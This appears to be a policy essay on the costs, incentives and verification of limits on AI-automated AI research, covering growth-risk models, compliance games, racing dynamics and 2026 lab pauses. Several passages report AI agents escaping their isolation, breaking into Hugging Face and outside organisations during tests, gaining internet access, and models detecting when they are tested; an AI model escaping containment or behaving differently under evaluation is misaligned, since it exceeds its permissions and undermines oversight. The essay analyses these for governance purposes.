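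How soon they reach that point depends on their risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At a risk aversion of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. People would run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times as rich and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. At a risk aversion of 2, they would stop after 4.5 years, become 57% richer and accept a 4% chance of extinction. Jones chose the yearly risks of 1% and 2% only for illustration and calls them "completely made up".

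His second model calculates the highest one-time risk of extinction worth taking to get the AI, so he doesn't have to guess the actual risk. He assumes that without the AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live to 100 on average.

| Risk aversion | AI raises growth to 10% | AI makes consumption unlimited | Growth of 10% and lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
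| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

It may seem odd that people would refuse an 8% risk in exchange for unlimited wealth. For a risk aversion above 1, the highest acceptable risk in that column is

1 / (1 + (γ − 1) × v) × 1 / (1 + (γ − 1) × g / r)

where γ is risk aversion, v is the value of a year of life (six years of consumption), g is ordinary growth and r is the rate at which people discount the future, including their chance of dying. Jones sets both g and r at 2%. With γ at 2, the first fraction is one seventh, because life today already provides six sevenths of the well-being that any amount of money could. The second is one half, because ordinary growth would provide half of the rest anyway. Unlimited wealth therefore adds only a fourteenth, or about 7%.

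Longer lives raise the acceptable risk because, in the model, extra years of life do not lose value as extra money does. With 10% growth and a risk aversion of 2, the acceptable risk would rise from 4.9% to 29% if AI halved the death rate. The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends much more on medicine than on economic growth, and the lower figures are more appropriate for someone who doubts that AI will soon double lifespans.

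Jones compares having this AI with never having it, which is different from choosing between having it now and having it later. Someone who would accept a 4% risk rather than give up AI forever might still prefer to wait two years if safety work would cut the risk to 1%. Jones acknowledges that waiting may be best while the risk can still fall. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* (2024) adds the option to pause to the model. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code behind the results on pausing. With the code corrected, a pause is worthwhile in some cases in the model.

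### Waiting to learn about harms

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a technology that might turn out to be harmful after parts of the economy have come to depend on it. Each industry can keep its old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. If a disaster reveals the harm, some industries can't switch back. An industry should adopt the new technology only when

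extra output now > yearly chance of disaster × chance of being unable to switch back × loss if stuck

The loss from being stuck with the new technology includes the output the old technology would have produced and any damage in excess of the new technology's output, added up over all later years and discounted.

Suppose a new technology produces 10% more than the old one, but after a disaster it would do damage worth 20% more than everything it produces. Suppose also that half of the industries using it could not switch back, that the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 3%, and that people discount the future at 5% a year. An industry should then adopt the new technology only if the yearly chance of disaster is below about 0.45%. If only one industry in ten would be unable to switch back, the limit rises to about 2.3%, so being able to reverse the decision makes a much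 higher risk acceptable.

If the new technology improves by 4% a year instead of 3%, the acceptable yearly chance of a disaster falls to about 0.36%. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the damage grows with the technology's abilities, so faster improvement makes a disaster worse. A short wait also gives up little of the total benefit, because most of it comes later. Faster improvement can still bring adoption forward for a while, since the new technology pulls ahead of the old one sooner, but eventually the reasons for caution outweigh this effect.

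Waiting helps in this model because each year without a disaster is evidence that none is coming. If people initially think there is a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous, and a dangerous technology would cause its disaster at a rate of 10% a year, then ten quiet years lower their estimate to about 8%. With the other numbers as before, the industry should wait about nine years. Acemoglu and Lensman also find, in a simple example of their own, that the best pace of adoption can be very slow.

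The result assumes that people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replies that people often discover harms only through use. Faster adoption is then generally better because problems appear sooner, and the case for it is stronger if people can reverse course.

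For automated research, each side seems right about different dangers. OpenAI learned from real use that its agents could escape their isolation, and it could repair the damage, but nobody could learn this way from an extinction. This suggests letting agents do work whose failures people can undo and delaying the rest. Neither model deals with research directly, though. Acemoglu and Lensman study a delay in using a technology that keeps improving, whereas a limit on automated research would slow the improvement itself.

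### When to launch superintelligence

Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) makes the strongest case that delay is expensive. Bostrom, a philosopher who has long written about the dangers of AI, considers only the interests of people alive today. They have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 more years. Launching it now rather than never then raises life expectancy if

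(1 − risk of universal death) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

Bostrom then adds the option to wait while safety research lowers the risk. The table gives the best delay for several starting levels of risk, without discounting future years.

| Yearly fall in the risk, as a share of what remains | Starting risk of 5% | Starting risk of 20% | Starting risk of 50% |
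|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Under his assumptions, people have a life expectancy of 40 years and about 2.5% die each year. Waiting another year is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than about 2.5 percentage points multiplied by the chance that the launch would succeed. If the risk is 20%, another year of waiting has to lower it by about 1.9 points.

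The first row describes an idle delay, in which nobody makes AI safer. In this model, an idle delay is never the best choice. It is better to launch at once or, if the risk is high enough, never to launch. With a discount rate of 3% a year and no improvement in the quality of life, never launching becomes the best choice at a starting risk of 50%. A limit on research can pass Bostrom's test only if people use the time to lower the risk.

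He also argues that the best time to wait is near the end, because safety researchers could make rapid progress once they had the finished system to study. In one scenario, the system is five years away and safety improves slowly until it arrives. If the starting risk is 20%, it would be best to build the system as soon as possible and then wait 1.3 years before launching it. This would count against slowing research now. At a starting risk of 80%, however, the best launch date is 2.2 years after the system would have arrived anyway.

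This plan is weak because it assumes that the danger starts only at launch. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, before the model's release. A lab that raced to build superintelligence and then paused would have the most dangerous system in history on its own computers and would be under strong pressure to use it. Some of the risk that Bostrom assigns to the launch would therefore already exist during the pause.

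His result on testing may be the most useful one for legislators. When he adds safety tests to the model, the best plan is to base the launch date on the system's results instead of fixing the delay in advance. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.3 to 3.2 years and reduces the risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years but slightly raises the risk. A limit that ends when a system passes good tests is therefore better than one that ends on a set date. However, today's models can often detect when they are being tested, which may make the results less reliable.

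### How much delay a research limit buys

In the models above, people can choose the length of the delay directly. But a limit on automated research would delay AI progress by much less time than the limit lasted, because labs would keep adding chips and people would keep doing research.

Training compute has grown about 4.5-fold a year, and algorithmic efficiency perhaps threefold. If a doubling of either improves models by the same amount, compute accounts for about 58% of the progress. If a two-year ban on automated research slows algorithmic progress by a quarter to a half, in line with the earlier estimate for a leading lab, total progress slows by 11% to 21%. After two years, AI is then two and a half to five months behind where it would have been. If algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year instead, the longest delay rises to about seven months. The delay could be much longer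 if AI progress was about to start accelerating in a self-sustaining way.

Even this delay might not last, because progress could leap forward when the pause ends. Bostrom lists this "overhang" effect among the ways a pause could backfire. Chips and algorithms could keep improving while AI development is paused, so the first systems built afterwards would be far more capable than the last ones built before. People would also have missed the chance to get used to the systems in between.

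For a ban on automated research, the overhang would consist mainly of improvements that agents could have found but people did not look for. Suppose that two years of the ban leave a lab ten months behind on algorithms. If the ban then ends and the lab's agents work through the backlog at twice the normal speed, the lab catches up in another ten months. The ban would have delayed the most capable systems for a while, but safety researchers would face twenty months' worth of new algorithms in those ten months.

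The evidence for this is indirect, since no government has imposed such a limit and then lifted it. The apple-picking model, which fits the evidence from early 2026 fairly well, implies such a backlog. OpenAI's quick reassignment of chips during its Astra restrictions suggests that a lab would not let its chips sit idle during a ban. Neither shows how fast a lab would catch up afterwards.

There are good reasons to doubt the leap would be large. Labs pay for new chips partly with revenue from better models, so slower progress would leave them with less money for hardware. They would also need to run experiments to work through a backlog, and they would have no more chips than without the ban. People would still have the chance to adapt, because labs could keep releasing new models made by human researchers. The overhang argument is stronger against a rule that stops all large training runs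 but lets companies keep buying chips. In either case, a government could reduce the leap by capping compute, as well as by lifting the limit in stages.

Even if AI eventually caught up completely, the delay would have been worthwhile if people had used it to make AI safer. But a full ban also takes AI away from safety researchers. Suppose it slows both safety research and algorithmic research by 40%. In two years, safety researchers do what would otherwise have taken them 1.2 years. Models meanwhile make about 1.7 years' worth of progress, because labs keep adding chips. By the time AI reaches a given level of capability, people will have done 28% less safety research than they would have without the ban.

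If the ban exempts safety research, the researchers do a full two years' work, which is 20% more than they would otherwise have done by the time AI reached the same level of capability. The exemption matters more than the length of the ban, although labs could easily abuse it. The calculation assumes that people can trust the safety research AI does. Someone who thinks they can't would put less value on the lost work, and would see the ban's main benefit as keeping people in control rather than buying time.

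### Who pays for the delay

AI companies would lose revenue, and some would lose their lead. But their objections are a poor guide to what is best for everyone else, because a company keeps much of the profit from moving fast and bears only part of the harm from a disaster. Acemoglu and Lensman find that companies in this position adopt a dangerous technology too quickly. Taxes set separately for each industry could correct this. If a government can't do that, it can still help by banning the technology in the most dangerous industries until the risk is low enough. For AI research, this would mean limiting agents only on the riskiest tasks.

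Some patients could die because of a delay. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If better AI could quickly prevent one death in ten, a four-month delay would lead to about two million deaths. It probably couldn't do so quickly, because, as Bostrom notes, new medical treatments need long clinical trials and then more time to reach people around the world. A ban on automated AI research would also leave doctors and biologists free to use the AI they already have. But a patient with two years to live can't make up for a late treatment the way a company can make up for late profits.

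A delay would give workers whose jobs AI can do more time to retrain, but others would wait longer for higher pay and cheaper goods. Acemoglu and Lensman count mass unemployment among the harms that AI might cause, so the delay itself would benefit some workers.

Older people have more reason to hurry than younger people. Under Bostrom's assumptions and with a 20% risk of catastrophe, someone who expects to live ten more years should want to wait only if each year of delay lowers the risk by about 8 percentage points. For someone with 60 years left, a fall of 1.3 points a year is enough. Jones and Bostrom both conclude that poor people have more reason to gamble than rich people, since they have more to gain from growth. This holds only if the gains from AI reach poor people, which is not guaranteed in either model.

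Later generations have the most to gain from caution, because a delay of a few months would make them only slightly poorer or less healthy at any given date, while extinction would mean that they never lived. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds that it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent, and that selfish decision-makers should accept an even larger one. The people who decide when to launch may therefore take more risk than is good for later generations, who have no vote on the matter.

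### Two opposite objections to the trade-off

Some people think this kind of calculation understates the harm of delay. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. Refusing the operation is also dangerous, and more people die each year that humanity waits. If superintelligence could end most disease and ageing, holding it back would be one of the most harmful things a government had ever done, even though nobody could name the victims.

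The comparison with surgery leaves out consent. A patient chooses surgery for himself, whereas a lab that launched superintelligence would be choosing for billions of people who could not refuse. Average life expectancy also doesn't show how the outcomes are spread. Bostrom's simple model still favours a launch when the chance that everyone dies is 90%. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the pro-acceleration position he finds in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* "abhorrent". In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, one reader feared that people would quote the calculation as support for acceleration although it assumes away most of the moral and practical problems. Someone replied in its defence that it was one part of a more complete moral view. Bostrom says that the paper does not by itself support any particular policy, and he leaves the interests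 of future generations for other work.

Others hold that no amount of growth could justify a risk of extinction. Jones's model supports this view in one case, where people care about the distant future almost as much as the present and AI does not make lives longer. The acceptable risk then falls to zero, even in exchange for unlimited wealth. Bostrom similarly showed in 2003 that very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely.

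But the result reverses if AI also makes lives longer. When Jones gives the future much more weight and assumes AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, because every later generation would enjoy the longer lives. So caring about the future can support either accepting or refusing the risk. Defenders of an absolute rule have to reject any trade of risk for benefit, for example by arguing that nobody has the right to gamble with everyone's life.

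Even an absolute rule against risking extinction would support only those limits on AI research that make extinction less likely. A ban that slowed safety research more than it slowed AI itself might not do that, so someone who placed no value on economic growth could still have reason to reject it.

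## Why firms and states might break a limit

Even if a limit is worth its cost to the world as a whole, it can collapse because each developer can gain by breaking it while the others comply. Anthropic calls the incentive to defect quietly "enormous", since whoever continues while others pause could take the lead. Whether a limit lasts depends on how that gain compares with what a cheater loses once its rivals find out.

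### The compliance game

Economists model this kind of problem as a repeated game. The same players face the same choice in every period, so each can punish the other later for what it does now. Suppose two developers agree to keep AI out of their research. Three payoffs, which can include security as well as money, describe each period:

- C is what each developer gets when both comply.
- D is what a cheater gets while the other complies.
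- P is what each gets when neither complies.

D is the largest payoff and P the smallest. Each developer would like to be the only cheater, but both prefer a working limit to an open race. Developers also value later payoffs less than present ones. With a discount factor (δ) of 0.9, a payoff of 10 in the next period is worth 9 today.

If the other developer discovers the cheating after n periods and abandons the limit for good, the cheater gets D for n periods and P from then on. A developer that complies gets C in every period. Complying is at least as good as cheating when

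δ^n ≥ (D − C) / (D − P)

As an illustration, if D = 10, C = 6 and P = 2, the right-hand side is 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, the left-hand side is 0.53 if the rival takes six periods to notice cheating and 0.48 if it takes seven, so complying is the better choice at six periods but not at seven. Complying forever is worth 60 today, while cheating is worth 57.5 with a six-period lag and 61.7 with a seven-period lag. If each period is three months, the rival has to notice within a year and a half for complying to remain the better choice.

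The table changes one number at a time.

| Change | Longest lag that compliance survives |
|---|---|
| None | 6 periods |
| Discount factor of 0.95 | 13 periods |
| Discount factor of 0.8 | 3 periods |
| Cheating pays 20 instead of 10 | 2 periods |
| Complying pays 8 instead of 6 | 13 periods |
| An open race pays 5 instead of 2 | 2 periods |

A company that may run out of money next year behaves like the impatient developer in the third row. The fourth row matters most for automated research, because a lab gains more by secretly keeping its agents when the feedback loop is stronger. A ban is therefore hardest to keep when it would slow AI the most.

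Governments can make cheating less attractive with fines. With a detection lag of seven periods, a fine of about 3.6 is enough to make complying the better choice again. With a lag of 12 periods, the fine must be about 62, which is more than six periods of the cheater's payoffs. No one can easily fine a state, so an agreement between countries depends even more on quick detection.

### When a lead lasts, and when cheating is dangerous

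The formula assumes that discovery puts both developers back on an equal footing, but a cheater may keep its head start. If it would still get 5 per period after discovery instead of 2, a developer has reason to comply only when the lag before discovery is at most two periods. If it would get more than 6, the threat of an open race no longer deters it, and rivals would have to catch it cheating before its lead became permanent.

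How soon rivals could catch up with a firm or state that broke a limit depends on how AI progress works. In the apple-picking model, rivals can catch up after one developer jumps ahead because the easy improvements run out. In a self-sustaining acceleration, a lead of a few months could keep growing. People who expect such an acceleration therefore have the strongest reason to want a limit, but they are also the ones with the least reason to trust a rival to keep it.

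The formula also leaves out the risk that cheating poses to the cheater. Suppose each period of cheating carries a 10% chance of an accident that ends the developer's payoffs for good. Cheating is then worth at most 53, even if nobody ever finds out, compared with 60 for complying. With these numbers, any risk above about 7% per period makes even undetected cheating worth less than complying. This deters a developer only if it believes the risk is that high, and AI companies disagree about the risk. Complying also doesn't protect a developer from a rival that cheats if the rival's accident would ruin everyone.

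A fixed end date also encourages cheating. Nobody can punish cheating by ending a limit that has already expired, so developers can cheat in the last few periods without penalty. If both developers expect this, each has a reason to start cheating a little earlier than the other, and in theory the limit unravels from the end back to the beginning. The problem is smaller if the limit ends when safety tests succeed, or if its penalties still apply after it expires.

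### How racing reduces caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams can get ahead by neglecting safety. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

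A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e measures the enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, the chance of disaster with k teams is

1 − μ / (e × k)

or zero when that number is negative. The table uses this formula, and the paper's longer ones for better-informed teams, with μ set at 2. The range of possible capability then counts for twice as much as dropping every precaution.

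| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them make a disaster more likely. So does more knowledge of rivals' capabilities, because a leader who can see a rival close behind takes more risks to stay ahead. In the compliance game, developers need to know quickly whether a rival is cheating, but telling them how capable the rival is could make them less careful. Inspectors could receive capability figures and publish only whether each lab complies. Armstrong and colleagues add, however, that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

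Letting agents do unchecked research is one of the shortcuts this model describes. If it speeds a lab up enormously, taking risks matters more than skill, so μ is low. When μ is near zero, the only stable outcome is for every team to take no precautions. A ban that everyone obeyed would remove the shortcut.

The model describes the extreme case in which the first team to finish wins everything. The teams choose their level of safety once and never meet again, so they can't punish one another. Real labs release one AI system after another and can respond to what the others do, which gives them more chance to cooperate than the table implies.

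### Pledges and pauses in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The old pledge had committed Anthropic to pause regardless of what its rivals did, and such a pledge puts a firm at the greatest disadvantage when the race is close.

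In June Anthropic described a different kind of restraint, saying it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so too, in a way everyone could verify. This is the strategy that supports compliance in the repeated game, but it has no effect until someone builds a way to verify compliance and gets the other developers to join. Anthropic also wrote that a credible pause must specify what starts it, what ends it and who decides.

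The employees' letter of July, *Pacing the Frontier*, shows that many people inside the labs would welcome a way to slow down together, but not what their employers would give up to get one.

Actual pauses had more immediate causes. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. It then decided case by case what could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimates that the extra monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it covers.

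The two-week pause in reinforcement learning that followed was only partial. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and evaluations continued, while OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI started that run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside organisations during tests, paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks that summer.

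OpenAI paused training again in September, after an agent gained limited internet access. The company had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and cut off internet access. It resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

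These episodes are good evidence that a lab will stop without any law when its own systems threaten to cause it serious trouble. They fit the version of the game in which cheating endangers the cheater. We can infer little from them about whether a lab would give up research that seemed safe for itself but dangerous for the world. OpenAI also decided alone when to stop and when to restart, without waiting for its rivals to do the same. During the August pause, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke of preparing for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI" (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

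The end of the September pause also shows why voluntary pauses are hard to match. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A rival that stopped on the same day as OpenAI and waited for the announcement before restarting would have been idle three times as long.

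Holding back a finished model is another form of restraint. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that the company's new requirements slow releases, and gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it was holding back to meet its safety standards. But Epoch AI was already testing GPT-6.2 Astra that month, so the delay had not held up the next model for long. A lab can also use an unreleased model in its own research.

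Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, tried in September to move from separate pauses to a common one. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed outside evaluators inside the labs, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match that. Evaluators do not slow a lab much, which helps explain why both companies agreed so readily. They could still make a later agreement on pace easier to keep, because noticing cheating sooner would shorten the lag in the compliance game.

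At the end of September, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord at the White House. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the administration was considering turning it into binding rules.

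CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies added deadlines to the accord on 3 December. They agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will only "aim" to have independent board committees review their compliance by the same January date. Keeping these commitments would show that six rivals can meet a shared deadline when nobody can penalise them for missing it. It would not show that they can keep to a limit on research, because none of the commitments requires a company to slow down.

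### Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and to hold a regular dialogue, which was due to meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The channel could help if, for example, runaway American AI agents broke into Chinese infrastructure and Beijing mistook this for a deliberate attack. But an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* pointed out that it is unclear what counts as an incident or who would answer the call.

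Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither government gives up much by agreeing to this. A machine that started a war by mistake would be a disaster for the country using it too, so each side has reason to keep the promise even if the other can't check.

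A limit on automated research would require much more than anything announced in September or November. Bessent said that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. *Racing to the Precipice* suggests that such controls could make the race either safer or more dangerous. In its model, when all teams know each other's capabilities, the leading team's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to 1. With a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.8. If chip controls increase the lead to 0.6 but raise the enmity to 1,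 safety falls to 0.6. Nobody can measure these quantities for real countries, but the dialogue could make the controls less dangerous if it keeps enmity from rising.

### Leakage and the lead

A limit in one country can push research into others. A company might move its AI agents to a foreign subsidiary, or its researchers might leave for a foreign competitor. People abroad could also do the research with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A government can order a lab to stop using its own model for research, but it can't recall copies they have already downloaded. The work might then continue at companies that take fewer precautions and don't let inspectors in.

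The need for chips restricts how far evasion can go. A government can try to follow chips across borders, as the United States is doing with its new controls on rented computing power. A small group could use an open-weight model to tune training code, but probably could not match a frontier lab's experiments.

The most common objection to a national limit is that it would let rivals take the lead. Anthropic makes a version of this objection, warning that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it lets the least cautious developers catch up. How quickly rivals would catch up depends on the size of the lead and how much the limit slows the country that adopts it.

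Based on the earlier figures, a ban on automated research would slow total AI progress at a leading lab by 11% to 21%. If its rivals kept their previous pace, the lab would lose a four-month lead, the estimated gap between the best closed and open-weight models, in 19 to 36 months. If the ban slowed it by 38%, as METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests, the lead would last less than 11 months. On all these figures, the lab would still be ahead after a six-month limit but not after a three-year one. The lead could disappear sooner if the rivals' own agents sped up their progress.

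Followers also learn from leaders' papers and products, so slowing the leaders would probably slow the followers somewhat too. Several of the leading labs are American, so one US law could end the race among them. It would not bind China, but Bessent himself thinks China is "probably many years behind" in making its own chips. If he is right, a short limit would put the US lead at less risk than his warning implies.

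A government could also have its limit take effect only when named countries adopt the same rule. This removes the risk of stopping alone, though each country may then wait for the others to go first. A government that started with small matching steps, such as an exchange of inspectors, would lose less if the other side failed to follow.

None of these replies works well if a lead of even a few months decides everything, because a limit that excluded a capable rival would then be dangerous for whoever adopted it. The objection is therefore strong against a long ban by one country, but much weaker against a short ban or one that covers every developer near the frontier.

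### What made past limits hold

Past attempts to restrain a technology have held best when breaking the rule brought little private gain, outsiders could see the activity, and only a few producers had to agree.

| Case | Private gain from cheating | Visibility | Producers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone-destroying chemicals, from 1987 | Low, thanks to substitutes | High | Few | Production almost ended |
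| Risky gene-splicing experiments, 1974–75 | Low | Moderate | Few laboratories | Scientists kept to a short pause |
| Biological weapons, from 1972 | High for a military | Low | Few states | The Soviet Union cheated in secret |
| English textile machinery, 1780s–1840s | High | Low | Many | Smuggling, then repeal |
| Automated AI research | High | Low | Few at the frontier, more behind it | Undecided |

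The chemicals are the most encouraging case. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical had been rising since about 2012, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The treaty survived even though the rise took about six years to detect, and emissions fell again. Cheating saved some factories a little money but gave other countries no reason to start producing the chemical themselves.

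The gene-splicing pause lasted less than a year, and the scientists who observed it expected to resume work under safety rules, so it resembles the short pauses of 2026 more than a ban lasting decades. The treaty on biological weapons is a closer match for such a ban. It had no inspections, and the Soviet weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people before defectors revealed its scale.

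A successful AI research agent could be worth billions of dollars to its owner and might give a country a military advantage. Much of its work looks like any other computing from the outside. Automated AI research therefore lacks the first two features that helped past limits hold. Erdil and Besiroglu say that the record is sparse because few, if any, earlier technologies could have raised output tenfold. Even the failures in the table may therefore understate the temptation to break a limit.

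It does have the third feature, at least for now. A handful of labs train the most capable models, and they depend on very few suppliers for advanced chips. The treaty on ozone-destroying chemicals used a similar concentration to restrict trade with countries that stayed outside, which reduced leakage and gave those countries a reason to join. A limit on AI research could do the same with chips by allowing only countries that accepted inspection to buy them. American policy does not yet offer China that bargain. In November Trump suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, but only if they were no longer the most advanced by then, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

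## Detecting violations, and why it gets harder

Developers have less reason to break a limit if others would soon notice, so how well a limit works depends heavily on what inspectors can see. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 mechanisms governments could use. Eight would look for covert projects. Twelve would apply to declared organisations, meaning labs and others that have told inspectors about their work. Five would check what declared chips are doing, and three would slow the spread of models and methods useful for AI research.

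Scher works at MIRI and has its draft agreement in mind, but many of his mechanisms could also support a narrower rule covering only AI researchers. He is unsure how easily countries could check on one another.

### How little hardware an idea needs

New ideas in AI can often be developed with few chips. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 pre-training innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and tried to find how much compute the experiments in each original paper had used. About half needed no more computing capacity than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. A cap of roughly 10²¹ total operations, the amount used to train the 2019 language model GPT-2, would also have allowed about half of them. Eight H100s could complete that many operations in under four days. Scher knows of no method that could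 reliably find every cluster of eight H100s in the world.

The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed even less computation. All the training runs in the paper that introduced it took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, which eight H100s could do in about three and a half hours.

Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He works at MIRI, and the result supports its case for restricting research as well as chips, so the limits of his study matter. Published papers usually leave out failed experiments, and few of the papers he studied included tests in large models. He also could not include methods that closed labs keep secret. Discovering the innovations therefore probably took more compute than he counted, though researchers who were short of chips would have found ways to use less.

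One trend makes detection easier. The number of operations needed for an innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, counting only innovations that needed a significant number. If that continues, a typical innovation in 2028 will use around 10²⁴ operations and 1,000 H100s, which would be much harder to hide.

### Why large tests stay visible

An idea that works on eight chips may not work in a large model, and practitioners report that many promising ideas fail at scale. Some improvements help more at scale. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites the study by Gundlach and colleagues, in which the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶.

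A realistic test of 10²⁵ operations would take eight H100s about 99 years. Finishing it in 100 days would take about 2,900 H100s. A secret group with a small cluster could therefore discover a method, but it could not show that the method works at the frontier without access to a much larger data centre.

Scher would have inspectors review the code for every training run above a certain size on monitored chips, looking for relevant methods that nobody knew before the ban. Software could do most of the review and keep the rest of the code confidential. The reviews would keep new methods out of the world's largest data centres even if inspectors never found the people who invented them. They would not stop a government that had built a large data centre in secret, which Scher considers the hardest problem.

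### People and AI systems as researchers

Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier of AI. The number could be as low as a few thousand, if only technical staff at the leading companies count, or as high as tens of millions, if every software engineer does.

The number of people to be interviewed greatly affects how many inspectors are needed. Interviewing 30,000 researchers twice a year, at eight hours per interview including preparation, would take about 300 full-time staff. Interviewing ten million engineers as often would take 100,000.

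Scher also guesses that making frontier research a crime would cut total effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because most companies would obey the law, investors would leave and the work would carry a stigma. He calls the figure speculative, and it depends on people believing that the authorities would catch them.

Violations of a rule on human researchers are easier to detect because leading scientists are scarce, and a government would struggle to recruit many of them into a secret project without anyone noticing. AI systems that do research need not be scarce, because anyone with the weights and enough chips can run more copies. Once AI systems can do most of the research, a secret project needs little except chips and has fewer employees who might report it.

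Inspectors can watch an AI system much more closely than a person. A lab can record every command an agent gives and the reasoning it writes down. Few people would accept such monitoring at work, and in many places it would be illegal. In a lab that cooperates, a rule on AI systems that do research is therefore easier to enforce than a rule on human researchers, but elsewhere it is harder.

### Finding a secret project

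Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would probably be the best sources of information about covert projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, shows how paid whistleblowing can work. It gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, lets them remain anonymous and protects them from retaliation. It has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010.

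Governments could set up a similar programme for AI quickly and with little intrusion on privacy. It would need another source of money, though, because no regulator can collect a fine from a foreign government's secret laboratory. People who report such a laboratory also risk more than their jobs, so Scher suggests offering them and their families asylum.

Inspectors would then need a way to follow up a report. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member country request an inspection of any site in another member country at short notice, and the inspected country cannot refuse. No country has ever requested one, so the convention provides a legal model but no practical experience. Military sites would be the hardest to inspect, because a visit could expose secrets that have nothing to do with AI.

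### Watching a known laboratory

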